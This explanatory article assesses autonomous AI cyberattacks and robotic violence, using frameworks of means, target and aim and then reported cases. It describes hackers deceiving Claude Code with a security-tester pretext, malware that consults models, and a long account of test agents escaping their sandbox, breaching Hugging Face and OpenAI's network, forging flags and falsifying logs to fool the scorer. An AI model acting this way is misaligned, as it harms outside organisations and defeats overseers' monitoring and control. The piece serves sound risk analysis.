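# Autonomous AI attacks and robotic violence: what is science fiction and what is a near-term risk

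## How to state a scenario so that it can be judged

An autonomous AI attack is a harmful act that an AI system carries out without a person directing each step. The term covers software that breaks into computers, as well as drones and other machines that use physical force on people. Public discussion often also includes the idea, familiar from films, of AI systems turning on humanity for reasons of their own.

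The evidence for these events varies because some have already happened, while others would need technology that nobody has shown to work. No evidence can settle the claim that "AI will attack", because it leaves open who wants the attack, how much the machine works out for itself and how people are harmed.

### How an AI agent works

Most current claims concern AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly observes, decides on an action, and carries it out with software tools or a machine. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which by itself only produces text. When that text specifies a tool and how to use it, the surrounding program runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model.

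Suppose a town library's website charges late fees a day too early, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The model receives the request with a list of files and outputs a command to open the file that calculates fees. The agent's program returns the contents. The model then outputs a command to run the website's automatic tests, and one fails because a book due on Monday incurs a late fee that same day. The model rewrites a line of code and runs the tests again. The Monday test passes, but a test for books due on public holidays now fails. The model revises the line again, every test passes, and the agent reports back and stops.

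The programmer never told the agent which file to open or that holidays mattered. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, published by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents like this one from workflows. Programmers fix the steps of a workflow in advance, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. The results of each step show whether the agent's work is on course. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, and points at which the agent waits for a person. Schluntz and Zhang also warn that errors can compound over many rounds.

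In *Designing agentic loops* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". The description also applies to hacking, where a refused login or an error message gives the agent feedback, just as a failed test does in coding.

Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At the next three, the user collaborates with the agent, then advises it, then only approves risky steps. At the highest, the user can only watch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. At the approver level, users may stop paying attention and approve whatever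 the agent proposes, and Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to prevent this.

### Means, target and aim

Those levels measure how often a person steps in. What the machine decides matters more for judging an attack, and there are three possibilities. With a choice of means, the machine decides how to reach a goal and a target that people set. With a choice of target, it also decides which system, object or person to act on. With a choice of aim, it pursues an end that no person gave it. "Choice" here means only that the program's output decides the matter, and implies nothing about wishes or awareness.

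The library's agent chose only the means. If the programmer had asked it to find and repair whichever fault annoyed borrowers most, it would have chosen the target too. If it had tried to abolish late fees when no instruction suggested doing so, it would have chosen an aim.

People often treat the first of these as if it were the last. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write that AI systems "can increasingly function as actors themselves". In support, they list the abilities to scout a network, find its weaknesses, write code to exploit them and carry out the attack. These abilities involve choosing the means of an attack, or at most its target. Their opening example shows how easily the people involved are overlooked. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gathered more than 1.5 million agent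 accounts within days, but about 17,000 people operated them, with nearly ninety agents each on average.

A common borderline case is an agent that is told to get the highest score on a test and breaks into another company's computer to look for the answers. The agent chose the method and the target, but its goal was still the score that people asked for, however strongly they would have objected to the method.

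Military writers describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop here is the sequence of decisions that leads to the use of force, not the agent loop above. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further intervention.

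Of the three kinds of choice, a machine with a human "in the loop" has only the choice of means. For example, a guided missile steers itself to the aircraft that a pilot picked. A machine with a human "on the loop" or "out of the loop" chooses the target, but a human on the loop can stop it in time. The machine doesn't choose the aim in any of these cases, because a commander still sends it out for a purpose.

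The distinction between means and target is subtle. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who names only a model of tank has not. A weapon that then searches for tanks of that model is selecting its own target.

The loop phrases also mislead in several ways:

- Much depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* takes the case of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch, and out of it once the missile's own radar takes over.
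- A supervisor may be unable to supervise. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the oversight is too thin to matter, and asks whether one operator could really manage a dozen such weapons.
- The phrases describe how an army uses a machine, which may be well short of what the machine can do. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the arms maker Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive has said that the operator makes the final decision on each strike.

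The Pentagon's directive also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so its categories do not officially apply to hacking. Nor have states agreed on a common definition of autonomous weapons. A scenario is therefore clearer when it specifies who chooses the means, the target and the aim, and avoids the term "loop".

### Cyber-terrorism and robotic violence

The standard definition of cyber-terrorism comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning (2000), in *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. She defines it as an unlawful attack, or threat of attack, on computers, networks or the information in them, made to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for a political or social end. The attack must also result in violence against persons or property, or in enough harm to generate fear. Her examples include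 deaths, explosions, plane crashes, contaminated water and severe economic loss.

This definition excludes most hacking. Theft and espionage don't qualify because the intruder wants money or secrets and usually hopes that nobody notices. Most ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, doesn't qualify either, because its purpose is money, even when the damage is grave. Protesters who block a website have a political purpose, but Denning compares them to people at a sit-in and excludes costly nuisances from the definition. She also describes how the Provisional IRA hired hackers to obtain the home addresses of police and intelligence officers, whom it planned to kill if its ceasefire terms were refused. The hackers helped terrorists, but the killings would have been carried out by ordinary means.

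The term "cyber-terrorism" was disputed from the start. In the same year Richard Clarke, then the White House's coordinator for counterterrorism, suggested "information warfare" instead, according to Nextgov's *Are cyberterrorists for real?* (2000). Denning called it a judgement call whether the politically motivated incidents of her day were harmful or frightening enough to qualify. For AI agents, the requirement of a purpose is the hardest part of the definition to apply. If an agent disables a hospital's computers in pursuit of some unrelated task, patients may die, but the event is not cyber-terrorism, because nobody meant to intimidate anyone. It may be just as bad, but it calls for different evidence, since no terrorists are involved.

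Robotic violence is physical force that a software-controlled machine directs at a person. This excludes accidents, such as a factory arm crushing a worker its sensors missed. A killing is ordered if people sent the machine to kill, even if they let the machine choose the victim or a criminal hijacked someone else's robot to do it. A killing is unordered if the machine directs force at a person although nobody told it to harm anyone. Ordered killings can also happen outside war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use autonomous weapons as well.

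Weapons that hit the wrong person fall between these cases. The Department of Defense calls this an "unintended engagement" and lists malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys among the failures that can cause one. The death is an accident if a fault sent the weapon astray, but if the victim happened to fit a description of targets that people gave the weapon, then people ordered the killing, even if the description was poor. Neither case shows that the machine had an aim of its own, even if a headline calls the drone "rogue".

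### The five links

A harmful scenario needs five things to be plausible: an aim, the ability, access to the target, a route from access to harm, and time before someone intervenes. Denning used a shorter test, asking whether there were targets whose failure could cause violence or severe harm, and whether there were actors with both the capability and the motivation to attack them. In 2000, she concluded that hackers had the skill but mostly lacked the motive, and that terrorists, who did have the motive, seemed to lack the skill.

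Ability is the link that AI agents change most directly. Denning cites a 1999 Naval Postgraduate School study which estimated that a group starting from nothing would need two to four years to reach the middle of three levels of cyber-terror capability, and six to ten years to reach the top one. An agent that does skilled work on command could shorten that time. The skill an attack takes depends partly on the software flaws it relies on. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists and the attacker has to discover the flaw. An n-day is a flaw that has already been disclosed or patched. It takes less skill to exploit because the attacker can start from a published description, but it works only on machines whose owners have not installed a fix.

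A violent group can have access to computer systems for years without using it to cause harm. In March 2000 the Tokyo police reported that the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which had killed 12 people with gas on the city's subway in 1995, had developed the software that tracked police vehicles. The cult had also written programs for at least 80 Japanese firms and ten government agencies. This work gave it a way into many organisations' systems, but Denning, describing the case two months later, still knew of no computer attack anywhere that had injured a person.

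The route is how an attacker gets from access to harm. An intruder who reads a power company's email has access to the company but cannot switch anything off from there. To do that, the intruder must reach an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment such as power plants, pumps and factories) and then make the equipment do something that its safety devices and staff do not prevent.

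The last link is enough time to do serious damage before people intervene. The Department of Defense requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the same test applies to a hacked network. Defenders may notice the intruder and disconnect the machines, or engineers may restore service before an outage becomes dangerous. Since all five links must hold at once, a scenario is at most as likely as its least likely link.

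Films tend to assume the difficult links without explaining them. In *WarGames* (1983), the US military has wired a computer directly to its nuclear missiles, and a teenager reaches it by telephone. The film assumes access and route. The machine doesn't have to choose an aim, because it is trying to win a game that the boy started. *The Terminator* (1984) assumes all five links. Skynet, a defence computer, decides on extermination, already controls the weapons to begin it, and decides too fast for anyone to step in.

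### Four grades of evidence

Once a scenario is specific enough, it can be given one of four grades based on the evidence for it. It is observed if it has happened outside a test. It is demonstrated if it has happened only in a test or simulation. It is buildable if all its parts exist but nobody has shown them working together, and speculative if it needs at least one part that nobody has shown to exist.

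Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Pentagon exercise, shows how the grades work. Specialists from the National Security Agency played the attacker and found weaknesses in the US power grid and the emergency telephone system that an adversary could exploit with tools freely available on the internet. They did not attack either system, so the participants' conclusion that service "could be disrupted" was a claim that such an attack was buildable. A 2026 test that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe went further, but its scope was narrower. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened and actively defended environment. The intrusion is therefore demonstrated, while a blackout remains buildable because the test did not include one.

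A grade reflects what people have seen so far, not how likely a scenario is. An attack graded buildable may be a month away if someone is working on it, and one graded observed may never happen again.

### One fear, three scenarios

"AI shuts down the power grid" leaves out whose grid is shut down, for how long, and on whose decision. We will assume that each version of this scenario leaves one large city without electricity for a day.

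In the first scenario, a militant group wants to frighten a government into concessions. It picks the company that supplies the capital's electricity and tells an AI agent to cut the power, and the agent works out how. In the second, the same group tells the agent to black out any large city in the country, and the agent surveys the power companies and chooses one. In the third, a business runs an agent for ordinary office work, and the agent works towards a blackout although nobody has mentioned electricity.

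| Scenario | Aim | Target | Means | Link to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout of a named city | People | People | Machine | Ability |
| Blackout of any large city | People | Machine | Machine | Access |
| Blackout that nobody asked for | Machine | Machine | Machine | Aim |

The first two scenarios are cyber-terrorism by Denning's definition, and both need the same kind of people behind them. They differ in how easily the agent can get in. An agent that must enter one particular company may find it well defended, while an agent that is free to choose can try them all and attack the weakest. The third scenario needs no terrorists, so evidence about terrorists' intentions is not relevant to it. It depends on whether an AI system would come to pursue such an end. It is also easy to confuse with a fourth event that would look the same to the public, in which a power company's own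 agent cuts the power by mistake during maintenance.

The route and the time are the same in every version of the blackout scenario. The attacker, human or AI, has to get from a computer network to the switches and keep the power off while engineers work to restore it.

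## Attacks in which people hand the hacking to AI

Criminals and government hackers already use AI agents to break into real computer systems, but it is usually unclear how much the agents decided. Reporters call an attack "autonomous" when a model ran it almost from start to finish, and sometimes when a model only wrote one of the programs the attackers used.

Most intrusions go through the same stages. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out what computers the victim has and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a flaw in that software and exploits it to get in. Once inside, the attacker collects passwords and other credentials and uses them to reach other machines, a step called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker copies out whatever seems valuable.

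At each stage, either a person or the model may decide what to do, and the one who decides may not be the one who does the work. Similarly, a manager who signs a firm's cheques decides who gets paid, even though the clerk who fills them in does nearly all the work.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of hackers misusing Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group's roughly 30 targets, spread across several countries, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

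The hackers built a program around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the hackers also claimed to work for security firms and told the model it was helping to test defences. Most of the tools Claude ran were open-source ones that professional testers use.

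Anthropic describes the campaign phase by phase, which makes it possible to separate the model's work from the operators' decisions:

| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of victim | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several victims' systems at once | Nothing further |
| Finding a flaw | Looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them | Nothing further |
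| Breaking in | Ran the exploit | Whether to go ahead |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. But in those minutes the operator decided to break in and to take the data. The percentage measures labour, and a person could still have stopped the attack before each escalation.

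People therefore chose the aim and which organisations to attack, and the model chose the methods. The model also picked which machines to try next inside a network, so whether it chose "targets" depends on whether the word refers to organisations or machines.

Claude's reports to its operators were unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent could detect some of these errors itself, for example by trying a false password, but a person would have to read a document that the model had labelled secret to find out that it was worthless.

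Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file traces, that other defenders could look for on their own systems. Outside researchers therefore can't check the number of break-ins, the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic's records should be good evidence of what Claude did, but the company acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If the operators spent days building their program or checking stolen files elsewhere, that time may be missing from the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic also sells the model, and in the same document it urges security teams to use AI for defence.

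### Malware that consults a model

Google has published the longest series of comparable reports. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks how attackers use AI, partly using investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware GTIG had found that queries a language model while running.

One such program, PROMPTSTEAL, came from APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group that used it against Ukraine. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts a model for commands that will gather information about the computer and copy documents, then runs whatever commands come back. It is a workflow rather than an agent, because the hackers had decided in advance what to steal and the model only supplied the wording of the commands, which an ordinary malicious program would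 already contain.

Google lists five malware families with new AI features. Attackers had used three in real operations, and the other two were experimental. PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental ones, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developers had disabled the rewriting function in samples that Google examined, and Google concluded that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. A headline about "self-rewriting AI malware" would have overstated what the program could do.

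Half a year later, malware was closer to being an agent. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) analyses PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program first identified by the security company ESET. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini, which returns where to tap or swipe, and the program then makes that gesture. The operators supply the goal separately, so they can use the same program for different purposes. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store.

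### A zero-day exploit that AI probably helped to write

In the same May report, Google announced the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. It worked only for attackers who already had a valid username and password. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

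Google inferred from the code that a model had written this exploit. The code was laid out as tidily as a textbook example and had many explanatory comments, including a severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack, though it doesn't believe they used Gemini.

The evidence that AI wrote the attack code is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. Investigators can tell a good deal about who wrote code from its style, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot for the code. The best clue to who found the flaw is what kind of flaw it was. The developer had written an exception into the software that contradicted its own security rule. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such contradictions because the software runs without crashing,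 whereas language models are fairly good at noticing them. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that AI found the flaw.

Even if Google is right on both counts, the model was used only for preparation. People planned the attack, and they would have needed to get stolen passwords elsewhere before they could use the exploit.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

By September 2026, Google's Mandiant had investigated an attack in which AI agents ran most of the operation, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker, who was probably after money, compromised an organisation's cloud computers and from there used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed problems as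 they arose and switched between network addresses without manual help. Because they worked from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

The attacker had broken into the cloud before the six hours began. A person also wrote the prompt and the agents' instructions, as IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* points out. Within those instructions, the agents appear to have decided most of the steps from reconnaissance to theft. They may also have chosen the victims, since nobody picks each victim by hand in a scan of this size. But scanning software selected victims automatically long before language models existed, so this alone is weak evidence of a new kind of autonomy.

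Google did not consider this case fully autonomous. In September it said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

### What Google found on the exploit_agent server

Ten weeks later, Google changed its assessment. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The tracker's main evidence is a staging server (a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen files) that the owner had left open to the internet.

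Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server held a set of cooperating agents called exploit_agent, connected to several language models. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to find the flaw that the update repaired, then drafts and runs an exploit. The server also contained data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers.

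Google infers that the operators speak Russian because the comments in their files are in Russian. It also infers that the system may have been a trial, because one comment calls it a "pilot". Based on data about the victims, Google judges that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google also states that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not identify the operator or the victims, or say how many victims there were. Google also does not establish that the attackers got the stolen data with an exploit the agents wrote. They could have obtained some or all of it by guessing passwords, since they had scripts for that on the same machine.

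Some news reports went beyond Google's claim. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that AI ran the attack "end-to-end", with no human at any stage. The Google sentence he quotes covers only discovery and exploitation, which are the middle stages of an intrusion. Scripts for the later stages existed, but that doesn't establish whether an agent or a person ran them. Somebody also set up the system, paid for or stole access to the models, and decided what the break-ins were for.

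Google seems to regard exploit_agent as an early version of something worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which would be between February and May 2027. This forecast suggests that Google doesn't consider exploit_agent to be such an attack.

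Attacks in which people choose the victims and an AI agent chooses the means have been observed. The automated step from a new patch to a working break-in has also been observed if Google's account, on which the public has to rely, is accurate. The published evidence shows only that an attack in which a model makes every decision from reconnaissance to theft is buildable. Attackers have automated each stage in at least one case, but nobody has published a case in which all the stages ran together without a person.

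The many articles about exploit_agent add little evidence because they all rely on one investigation by Google. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced the findings, also promotes Google's AI Threat Defense product. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and Google did publish details that weaken its story, such as the agents' lack of stealth. An independent examination of the server's contents would add more evidence than further news reports.

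### Other criminals and states

Many attackers can download a program similar to exploit_agent instead of building one. Security professionals use open-source agent programs for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Attackers now use the same programs without permission.

The best known of these programs is ARTEX. On 13 November 2026 the FBI, which doesn't sell security products, warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine says the victims include South Korean financial institutions. An attacker used another program, CAIRN, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Another attacker scanned organisations across Asia from late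 August to early October with a modified version of PentAGI. Google says these programs automate separate steps of an intrusion, a weaker claim than it makes for exploit_agent.

One hacker gave up more control by letting an AI agent choose its targets as well as its methods. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, traced the campaign to a Chinese-speaking person who directed a DeepSeek model through the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched for possible targets, fetched tools to exploit them and started attacks without human intervention. But the hacker also broke into systems by hand, and Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to that manual work.

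State-backed groups have also experimented with handing hacking to AI, with mixed results. In May, Google reported that a group probably linked to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. A separate Chinese espionage group tried to build an automated attack program with Gemini, but Help Net Security reports that Google disabled the group's accounts before it got any further.

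Attackers sometimes exploit the victim's own AI tools. Help Net Security reports that suspected North Korean hackers posed as recruiters to reach staff at cryptocurrency companies. Once inside, they changed a coding agent's settings in the companies' files so that starting the agent would also download a backdoor. A headline could call this an "AI attack", even though people planned it and chose the victims, and the agent made no decisions.

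Running hundreds of agents is expensive, and Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, so some steal access. In 2026, Mandiant dealt with several break-ins in which intruders ran up AI bills on a victim's cloud account. Some bills exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the intruders. Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to calculate charges. Attackers who steal access or buy it at these prices can afford to run agents that fail most of the time.

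The attackers' agents are also easy to notice. Google's analysts write that they "trade stealth for velocity", because an agent that tries everything quickly produces a lot of suspicious traffic and leaves recognisable traces in its code. This is a serious drawback for spies, who may want to read a ministry's email for years, but it matters less to a thief who needs the passwords only once and can leave before anyone reads the alert.

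### The time between patch and attack

When a software maker fixes a flaw, it has to distribute the fixed code. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand to exploit n-days. With exploit_agent, somebody set up language models to do it continuously.

A campaign against PaperCut, a company whose software manages office printers, shows how little time defenders may have to respond. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in its servers in late August 2026, before the flaws became public. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. A much larger wave of attacks came four days after disclosure.

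The security firm GreyNoise tracked that wave and counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker took credentials from 280 victims. According to NDTV, the attacker used OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model to deploy hundreds of AI agents, and went from an empty workspace to control of a first victim's machine in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

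The PaperCut case is stronger evidence of harm than exploit_agent because GreyNoise counted victims and timed the break-ins, although Google makes the bolder claim about autonomy. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. GreyNoise's account fits that description.

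An exploit written quickly may not work. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them useless and probably written by AI, according to Otto. Security teams still had to spend time testing each one to find out whether it was dangerous. An attacker's agent also has to find out which exploits work, but it can try one on a real server and move on to the next if it fails.

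Zero-day attacks have increased as well. Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026, and 22 in August. These figures are not enough to attribute the whole increase to AI. They include only attacks that somebody noticed, one month is a short period, and a count of flaws doesn't record who or what found them. Google also sees a reason for attackers to prefer n-days to zero-days, since a patch narrows the search to a small amount of changed code.

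The four days in the PaperCut case matter more to defenders than the monthly totals. Many organisations test an update before installing it, because a faulty one can stop their systems. An organisation that installs updates once a week may be exposed when an attack like this one begins, even if a fix is ready on the day the flaw becomes public.

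## AI agents that broke into systems nobody told them to attack

In 2026 several AI companies reported that agents they were testing had attacked outside organisations without being asked to. These cases differ from attacks by criminals and spies, who intend to break into systems even when they let an AI agent choose the victim. In the largest case, in July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

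Two accounts published on 26 August supply most of the detail. OpenAI summarises its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and sets it out in full in a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they state that it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

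### The assigned test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. In each task, the agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To find the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards present in the versions its customers use. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer with no internet access.

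An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the later attack. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

Some of the tasks were impossible because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included program flaws that gave an attacker no way in. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

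### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the isolation meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet had failed. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help in a place where other agents could find the message. About 1,200 agents used this place as an improvised message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

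The agents soon divided up the work. Some looked for flaws, others for passwords, and one became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents often coordinated poorly, duplicating work, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers. After one agent showed how to do it, hundreds of others stopped what they were working on and joined in. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 attackers and find that over 90% of the agents then active on the board took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

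Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including about two and a half days of activity inside its systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared related to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. That is a small share of what Hugging Face stores, but the agents got much further into the company's own systems, running code on 41 servers, collecting passwords and keys, and downloading four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into public datasets.

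The agents could have done more damage. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised change to its software reached users, but cautions that this doesn't mean the agents couldn't make changes. OpenAI confirms that they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, but the change was never released. Many developers download what Hugging Face publishes, so a released change could have spread the intrusion to other organisations.

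Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs stopped then. OpenAI had not stopped the agents, because it did not yet know that they had attacked anyone.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem, as its own reports acknowledge:

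| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had gained administrator access | Repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
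| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network | Stopped the tests, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told the company |

After 13 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. This activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in if they had not also attacked its own systems.

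OpenAI already had automatic monitors that might have caught the agents, but it did not run them on these tests. These monitors looked for signs of dangerous behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that models of this kind write out before they act. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

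### What the agents were looking for

The agents did not need Hugging Face to pass their test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's automatic scorer checked only the flag.

However, some agents had found the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not include that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. Learning this seems to have mattered more to the attack than stealing answers.

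OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions online, which it names as a primary driver. Hugging Face's investigators also thought that the intruder was looking for reference solutions. But METR and Redwood's explanation fits better with OpenAI's own report that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. An agent seeking only the answer would have had no reason to continue. Under both explanations, the purpose of the attack was to get a better score.

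In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but recognising this did not reliably stop them. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

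A chain of thought is imperfect evidence because it is text that a model produces, and it may leave out some of what led to an action. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions so the scorer would not detect how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, with little or no sign of attempts to deceive people. Since the agents made little apparent effort to hide their reasoning, that reasoning is still the best available evidence of what the attack was for.

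### Reward hacking

AI researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It results from how developers train models. A model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the grader can only measure a stand-in for what the developers want.

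The agent that repaired the library's late fees could have made every test pass by either correcting the calculation or deleting the test that kept failing. If the grader only counts failed tests, both get full marks, so a model that happens to delete the test in training will become more likely to do something similar next time.

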